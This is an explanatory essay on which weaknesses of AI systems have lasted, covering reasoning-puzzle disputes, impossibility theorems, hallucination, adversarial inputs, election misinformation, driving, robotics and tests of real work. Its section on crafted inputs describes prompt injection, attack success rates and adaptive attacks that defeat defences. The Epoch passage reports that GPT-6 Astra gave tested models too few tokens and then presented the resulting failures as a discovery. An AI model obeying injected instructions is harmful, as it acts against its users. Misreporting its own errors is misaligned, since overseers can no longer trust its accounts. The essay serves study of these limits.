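Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models had to print every move, and that a 15-disk tower needs 32,767 moves, too many to fit in the 64,000 tokens available. Models wrote a correct program to print the moves when asked for that instead. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked the models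 wrong for failing to solve it. He later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors.

The objection about the river is correct. The objection about length is right for the tallest towers but doesn't explain the whole collapse. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 10-disk tower needs about 10,000 tokens, which fits within the token limit, yet accuracy was already near zero at that height. A small, steady error rate explains more of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish a 7-disk tower on 88% of attempts, a 10-disk tower on 36% and a 12-disk tower on 2%. That looks like a sudden collapse, though the model is no worse at any single move. A steady error rate doesn't explain why the models thought less as the puzzles got harder.

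Later work supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, but easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions. That November, Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They didn't need a better model. They asked a small, cheap one for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Their prompts supplied the strategy, so the method removed the weakness in carrying out a long plan, not in finding one.

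### Did developers patch the failures one at a time?

Sceptics reasonably reply that a model can answer an old question correctly while the weakness behind it remains. Published failures end up in the next model's training text, and developers who read their critics can train a model on the exact questions the last one got wrong. New questions of the same kind are needed to check whether the weakness is gone.

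Sceptics are sometimes right that a model has only learned the answers to known questions. An instructor writing for Mind Matters (2023) gave ChatGPT two statistics questions that GPT-3 had failed, and it got both right, but the questions and answers were online. On a new exam, ChatGPT again did badly on questions that needed critical thinking. Letter counting also supports the sceptics, because models that had learned the answer for "strawberry" still made mistakes with a misspelled version.

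The evidence on Winograd schemas is mixed. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, note that one large training collection contains 58.2% of the original puzzles. They reworded the sentences of WinoGrande, a larger and harder successor, and every model they tested did worse. Llama 2's largest version fell from 78% to 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet memorisation made little difference when they checked for it, so the models' skill was real but fragile. The rewording also changed how the researchers calculated a model's choice, which may account for some of the drop, and the models tested were far from the best of 2025.

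Marcus and Davis's questions give the sceptics less support. Alexander tried a similar new question alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of patching. *ChatGPT 4 solved all the gotcha problems I posed* describes trick questions from a little-known author, whom OpenAI had no obvious reason to study. ChatGPT 3.5 failed most of them, and GPT-4 got them all right. The economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-4 a midterm exam he had just written, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* records a score of 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. Together with the statistics exam, these results suggest that the weaker model had improved mainly on familiar questions and the stronger one more generally.

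The picture bet's five prompts were public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them. Training on those prompts wouldn't explain the 2026 picture of the horse, the astronaut and the pelican, which combined the parts in a new way. Memorisation can't explain PaLM's recovery on the inverse-scaling tasks either, because Google trained the model before the prize's organisers collected the tasks.

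Researchers have tested the reply most thoroughly in mathematics. In 2024 Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new school problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on them, a sign that they had partly memorised the original, but the strongest models lost little or nothing. Apple researchers got a more worrying result that year when they added irrelevant remarks to school problems, such as that a few of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models' scores fell by as much as 65%, while the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by less than a fifth. So models could solve new problems but were easily distracted, though the reasoning models less so. The olympiads use new problems every year, and an open problem has no published solution to memorise.

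Developers deliberately worked on this weakness by training models heavily on mathematics. But people also learn mathematics by practising on many problems and then solving different ones. Sceptics have a much stronger objection when they argue that a model has learned particular answers than when they argue only that it has practised.

Critics could also make the reply easier to test. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepts that many of the systems he and Davis made fail have improved, and asks what it means that they can keep making new ones fail. One commenter under the GPT-4 results answered that if some class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to turn it into a benchmark that models keep doing badly on. Carlini similarly asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it now, along with the result that would change their mind. Vitor did roughly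 that in 2022, which made it possible to lose the bet.

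## Can a proof or an argument from principle show that a weakness will last?

Some researchers have gone beyond listing tasks that models fail and have tried to prove, or argue from first principles, that a kind of system can never do certain things. Such an argument could support a claim about models nobody has built yet. Several of the proofs are correct, but they cover less than many readers assumed.

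### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that adds up weighted evidence for and against a conclusion and answers yes if the total is high enough. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) worked out what such machines can't do.

The best-known example is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". There are two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 only when they differ. Suppose that a perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *b* answers 1 whenever *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is at least 0. To be right every time, it must satisfy four inequalities, which the university lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* set out:

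| Inputs | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | *b* < 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≥ 0. Adding the first and last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0. They can't both be true, so no weights work, and more training can't help.

The book's own results are more general. Minsky and Papert let each vote come from a test that covers several points of a picture. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one test covers the whole picture. They also proved that if each test covers only a small region, a perceptron can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces, with a possible change at each end. Either change alone joins the pieces, but making both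 leaves the figure in two pieces. Each change alone must therefore raise the total vote enough to turn a no into a yes. No test covers both ends, so the two increases add up when both changes are made, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes.

A network with one extra layer between input and output, called a hidden layer, can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. The final unit subtracts the second from the first. The result is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.

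Researchers in the 1960s knew that larger networks could do this, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to networks with more layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they had not proved and did not claim to have proved.

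Many people nevertheless read the book as a proof that neural networks had no future. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that it had shown "something much less than this". By then, researchers had trained a network with a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or, though it took 2,232 rounds of practice. Papert was not very impressed. In an expanded edition of the book that year, he and Minsky predicted that networks trained by gradually adjusting their weights would fail to scale up. Developers now train language models this way. The 1969 theorem about perceptrons still holds, but their guesses about larger networks were wrong.

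### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument from principle about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to get across.
2. A language model, as they define it, learns only by predicting text, so it sees the form of language and nothing else.
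3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover its relation to things outside language.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it sees.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

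The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller's argument is partly a prediction about behaviour, since they write that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads them as predicting that harder questions would expose the octopus. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which gave useless advice, such as punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", which they argued was beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

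The prediction about arithmetic failed the same year, because GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

The argument's weak point is its third premise, at least as a claim about behaviour. Bender and Koller reasoned that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But a learner that lacks meaning in their sense can still pick up general rules, as GPT-3 did for small sums. Text also reflects the structure of the world it describes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites work that matched text-only models' internal representations of words to image models' representations closely enough to pick out the right visual concepts. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) had argued that a model could in principle master language from text as well as a human does.

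Bender and Koller answer some of this. By their definition, useful replies don't show that a system has learned meaning. They also exempt systems that learn from more than form, such as those also trained on pictures, and accept that even the tests programmers include with their code could provide some of the missing link between form and meaning. Developers now post-train chatbots on human preferences and train many of them on images, so the argument doesn't cover those products. Bender and Koller also point out that children don't seem to learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who watch German television, for example, don't pick up German from it.

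Their discussion of translation shows how little we can learn from the argument about later systems. They acknowledge that it would seem to contradict them if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched sentences. But they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be right, but if every success can be explained this way, the argument doesn't predict any particular failure, and we can't use it to tell which weaknesses will last.

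### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Processing tokens in parallel makes them fast to train on many chips. But because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input gets more computation without getting more sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem. They proved that if the precision of the numbers inside a transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length, where each gate checks whether the number of its inputs equal to 1 reaches a threshold.

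Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps two cups. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't track the ball through arbitrarily many swaps. If so, every transformer that must answer in one pass will fail once there are enough swaps. Under similar unproved assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass.

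They also note that the result concerns exact solutions to sufficiently large problems, so it doesn't rule out solving small ones. They add that it doesn't apply when a model can read its own earlier output, as a chatbot does whenever it writes more than one token. With a chain of thought, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. Each step then requires only the last position and the next swap, which a fixed number of layers can handle.

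In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, including the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). This class of problems, called P, is the usual definition of what is manageable. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), notes that most modern language models use this kind of intermediate reasoning.

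Models may still fail on some problems in P, because the theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The number of steps could also be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a method that needs *n*³ steps would require a billion written tokens. A weakness that is no longer a limit in principle can therefore last because overcoming it takes too much computation.

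### Errors that build up

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If each token is wrong with probability *e*, then all *n* tokens in an answer are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, all tokens are right 37% of the time in a 100-token answer, and about once in 23,000 attempts in a 1,000-token answer.

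The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays the same, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that a transformer can use its earlier output, and cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence. It also cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could ruin an answer, a 100-token answer would have 9 chances to fail and a 91% success rate.

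Correction can make an even bigger difference. Suppose that an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, so the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the agent can take ten times as many steps as it could without correction before reaching the same risk of failure.

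Agents in 2026 do a lot of this checking. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so a typing mistake at step 20 needn't ruin step 200. Proofs are an even harder test because one invalid step can break the whole argument, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified every step of the Riemann Hypothesis proof that Alpöge found with Claude. Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower puzzle of more than a million moves by voting on each one, which removed mistakes before they could affect later moves.

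LeCun's worry is still reasonable where nothing removes the errors. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in a model's description of a simulated world. When the model fed its predictions back into itself, the false fact kept affecting later predictions. The effect faded when the model reasoned through explicit intermediate steps without reusing its earlier predictions. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for a single long run under idealised assumptions. It also finds that splitting the run into segments with resets stops errors from building up.

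Length itself may not be the cause. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, on tasks with one overall reward, performance depends on how closely the model has learned to match the behaviour it imitates, and needn't depend directly on the length of the answer. Longer answers may be harder to imitate, but better training can improve the imitation.

### Theorems about false answers

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination, and two well-known theorems say that some hallucinations are unavoidable.

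Kalai and Vempala proved the first in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns models that predict text well and are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often things occur. Suppose the training text mentions many people's birthdays, and 20% of these mentions are the only one of that person's birthday. By a standard result in statistics, about 20% of the birthdays in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model produces unfamiliar birthdays about as often as real text does, but it has no information about the true ones, so roughly 20% of the birthdays it writes will be false. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts like these and not to things a model can derive, such as sums.

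Xu and colleagues proved the second in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version of the proof, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

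This theorem applies to any computable model, whatever its design or training data, so adding a search engine or other software doesn't avoid it. However, the proof picks the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and real facts, such as people's birthdays, aren't set that way. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version but argues that enough good training data can make the errors very rare. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all answers, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a million but only one in every million whole numbers is a multiple.

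Both theorems also allow a system to avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) rules this out by counting refusal as a failure, using the example of asking a model to write a sentence it is incapable of writing. That makes sense if the goal is to complete every task, but a lawyer looking for a precedent would much rather have a refusal than an invented case.

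*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess instead of abstaining largely because training and benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 300, it gets about 730 right and 270 wrong, and if it abstains, it gets 700 right and none wrong. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives it about 73% for guessing and 70% for abstaining, even though abstaining is more honest.

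Their remedy is to change how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. For example, a benchmark could give one point for a correct answer, subtract three for a wrong one and give zero for abstaining. A model with a probability *p* of being right would then gain *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. Under this scoring, the guesser's total would fall to 730 − 810, or −80, while the other model would keep its 700 points.

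A model that abstains too often isn't much use, and to abstain at the right times it has to detect when its answer is unreliable. But because a model can abstain, false answers are partly a problem of incentives, which developers can change. Models still make many false statements, but these theorems alone can't explain why deployed products make as many as they do.

### Which system, and which inputs?

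How far a theorem applies to a real product depends partly on whether it covers the whole deployed system or only one component, and on whether it limits average performance or only worst-case performance.

| Result | What it covers | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert on exclusive-or | A network with no hidden layer | Getting all four cases right |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | One pass, without written steps | The worst case, on long enough inputs |
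| *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* | A calibrated model that doesn't abstain | The average rate of certain false statements |
| *Hallucination is Inevitable* | Any computable system | The worst case |

A theorem would be much stronger evidence of a lasting weakness if it covered the whole system and showed that failures must be common on the inputs people actually use. None of these theorems does both. Even general limits on computers can leave many practical problems solvable. Most theorists think that no efficient program can solve every large satisfiability problem, a type of logic puzzle, yet engineers routinely solve very large ones with programs because the puzzles they meet in practice are often easier than the worst case.

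Worst-case results matter more when an attacker chooses the inputs. A person asking ordinary questions may never come across the rare one that a system gets wrong, but an attacker will look for it.

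## Which weaknesses of AI systems have lasted, and why?

Since 2013, attackers have known how to find inputs that mislead neural networks, and developers still can't reliably stop them. Few AI weaknesses have lasted that long. Several others from the past decade remain, but most have shrunk. Another, which seemed well established in the spring of 2026, was gone by September.

### Inputs crafted to mislead

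Image classifiers are programs that name what a picture shows. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a classifier mislabel nearly any picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered pictures often misled other classifiers too, including some trained on different data.

Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, to measure progress in defending classifiers against altered pictures. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained a classifier on altered pictures, and it got about 46% of the altered test pictures right. In 2024, a classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues got 74% right. Good classifiers get nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures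 right.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that more data and computation would slowly raise the score to a plateau near 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some of the changes make a picture look like something else. The last 10 points are therefore a fault in the test, but the gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness. They thought it impractical to close most of that gap by scaling up training alone.

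Defences have often been much weaker than their designers believed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven worked mostly by hiding the information that standard attacks use, and attacks designed to get around this broke six of them completely and one partly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models. The designers of most of these had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

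Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, matters more now that agents read web pages and email for users. Greshake and colleagues described it in early 2023. A model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts it should obey.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 34% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. The last figure is lower than the roughly 99% expected if attempts were independent, but it is still far too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account. The next month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never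 be fully solved, and Ariel Fogel still called it unresolved in mid-2026.

Software around the model can help prevent prompt injection. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had an agent commit to a plan before it read any untrusted text, so that the text couldn't add new actions. Their agent completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The drop is modest, but some tasks require an agent to change its plan based on what it reads, and a false statement in a document can still mislead a protected agent.

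### False statements of fact

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

Voting questions provide more recent evidence. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). The experts rated over half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026, Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

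McQue's story on misleading answers drew on an October 2026 test of seven chatbots, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the results. On questions about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. If errors were independent, someone who asked five such questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong or outdated answer and a 26% chance of getting at least one misleading answer.

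These figures fall over time, but they don't establish a trend because the researchers asked different questions and marked the answers differently. Results looked worse in another review that autumn, which covered 3,000 voter guides written by AI. Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

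The differences between chatbots are more informative. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off, because the researchers used its developer interface for part of the work. The researchers said their own comparison with the web version gave similar results. Either way, a limit common to all language models can't explain why one product did several times worse than another in the same month.

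Part of the remedy is routine updating. A registration deadline can change after training ends, and a model that relies on memory or an outdated web page will get it wrong. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a connection to Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors changes. The connection was live across the United States by October 20.

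Developers can also train models to abstain. OpenAI reported in 2025 that, on a test of obscure facts, its o4-mini model answered 75% of questions incorrectly and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. Their rates of correct answers were almost the same, at 24% and 22%, so the drop in wrong answers came from abstaining more often. The theorems about unavoidable false answers don't rule out this kind of improvement.

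Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tests new models, wrote that Claude Fable 5.2's unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). This is one user's judgement of one of the strongest models, and it doesn't contradict the voting test, which included quick, free products such as Google's AI Overviews. False statements may now be rare when people use the best models carefully, but still common in the answers most people see.

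How accurate an AI system needs to be also depends on what people would use instead. When NPR tested chatbots on foreign propaganda in August 2026, the chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

### Automated driving

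Three predictions about self-driving cars turned out to be wrong. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

Self-driving cars could already handle ordinary driving in 2016. That year, test drivers in Google's cars in California reported taking over 124 times in about 636,000 miles, or roughly once every 5,100 miles. At that rate, an American who drives 13,500 miles a year would have had to take over two or three times annually, possibly with very little warning. A passenger on a demonstration ride would probably have seen no mistakes, but the car was nowhere near safe enough to run without a driver.

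Rare failures are also hard to measure. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016). A car exactly as safe as that would have a 5% chance of driving *m* miles without a death when

e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *m*) = 0.05

which gives *m* = 275 million. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than people, a company would therefore need 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

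Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 it provided about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The difference is large, although the researchers had a stake in the result and 56.7 million miles is only a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to assess the death rate.

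Unusual events still cause trouble for self-driving cars. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation to its remote staff that some of the cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo also recalled its software that month because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Because a fleet's cars share software, one gap in it can affect all of them at once.

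Sceptics in 2016 were right to doubt the predicted dates for driverless taxis, but Waymo later showed that the taxis could work. It narrowed the problem by using more sensors than a Tesla, mapping each area in detail, keeping people available to help, and expanding city by city. Driving anywhere a person can, in any weather, is harder, and at the start of 2026 no company sold a car that could do it.

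### Robot hands

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded all 50 towels in a test, none of which it had seen before, but it took about 25 minutes per towel. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube. The hand finished 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gave a lack of data as one reason.

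By late 2025 robots were more capable but still far from doing housework unaided. The company Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours in one day. In a contest that year with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The company Physical Intelligence had trained an early model on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data, which is just over a year. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement, but the gap is still large. Text was already on the internet, whereas someone has to operate a robot to record how it moves.

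Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argues that even this comparison is too optimistic. People rely on thousands of touch sensors in each hand, but most robot data consist of video and joint positions. If Brooks is right, collecting more of the same data won't be enough. Goldberg is more hopeful. He proposes first building useful robots with conventional engineering, then having them learn from the data they collect at work. Waymo's cars improved in a similar way.

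### Learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few actions as possible. People can solve all of the games. Every leading AI system scored below 1% at launch, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in Research & Development World. Newer models were no better in May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

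There was good reason that spring to count this weakness as lasting, but on September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored up to 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 62.7% is the fair comparison with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

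The table shows Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its earlier reasoning preserved than at the highest setting with only its notes. Most of its remaining failures therefore came from losing track of what it had worked out, which developers could fix without retraining the model. But better memory can't account for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, since both models had only their notes.

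ARC Prize had expected AI to keep using more actions than people even after it could finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so this doesn't show that a model can learn a new job or physical skill as quickly as a person. But AI's weakness at learning unfamiliar interactive puzzles lasted less than six months after measurement began.

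### Epoch AI's test of real work

Models do worse on office work than their benchmark scores suggest. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, gave the best agents three tasks that Epoch's staff had done. The agents failed all three. Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then built a larger set of tasks from its regular work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Graders marked the results by hand against criteria that Epoch applies to its own staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, with an average of 65%.

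In November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Astra and Fable are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index did not reflect the 17-point difference between them on this work.

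The models were better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding, than at jobs that required judgement. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In an experiment for the October round, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

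A model can meet 82% of criteria on average and still produce almost no work that is ready to use. If a piece of work has to meet 20 criteria and the model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it will meet all 20 in only 2% of attempts. At 95% per criterion it will succeed in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true success rates are higher than these, but scores can still rise for a long time before the amount of usable work starts to rise much faster.

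Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test with 50 professional tax assignments, uses a strict threshold of this kind. The best model met at least 95% of the grading criteria in 10.8% of attempts. Surge sells data for training models, so it benefits from finding weaknesses in them, but a strict threshold is reasonable here because a tax return with a serious mistake isn't much use to a client.

Epoch dropped a simple charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate such charting. Removing solved tasks can hide progress because the remaining tasks are harder.

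The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, also shows rapid progress. The highest completion rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*; Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*), though even the best agents still fail most projects.

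Original research looks harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to match a training technique from a recent paper they had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique produced.

### Lasting, or just not good enough yet?

Vulnerability to misleading inputs is the weakness most likely to last. Scores on fixed tests have improved, but adaptive attackers have broken successive generations of defences, and no known training method makes a model safe against someone who can keep trying. Developers may still make agents safe enough by restricting what the agents can do. The weakness would then remain in the model but matter less to users.

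Office and freelance work belong in a different category, because AI systems are improving at them but still fall short. The best average score rose 17 points between two reports published three weeks apart, although a model that fails every task by Epoch's standard looks as bad as one that can't be improved. Driving was in the same category for much of the past decade, when systems were getting better but were unusable without a person at the wheel. Robot hands were probably still in it at the end of 2025. False statements are harder to categorize, because they are less frequent in some systems but common enough in widely used ones to mislead voters.

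### What do the surviving weaknesses share?

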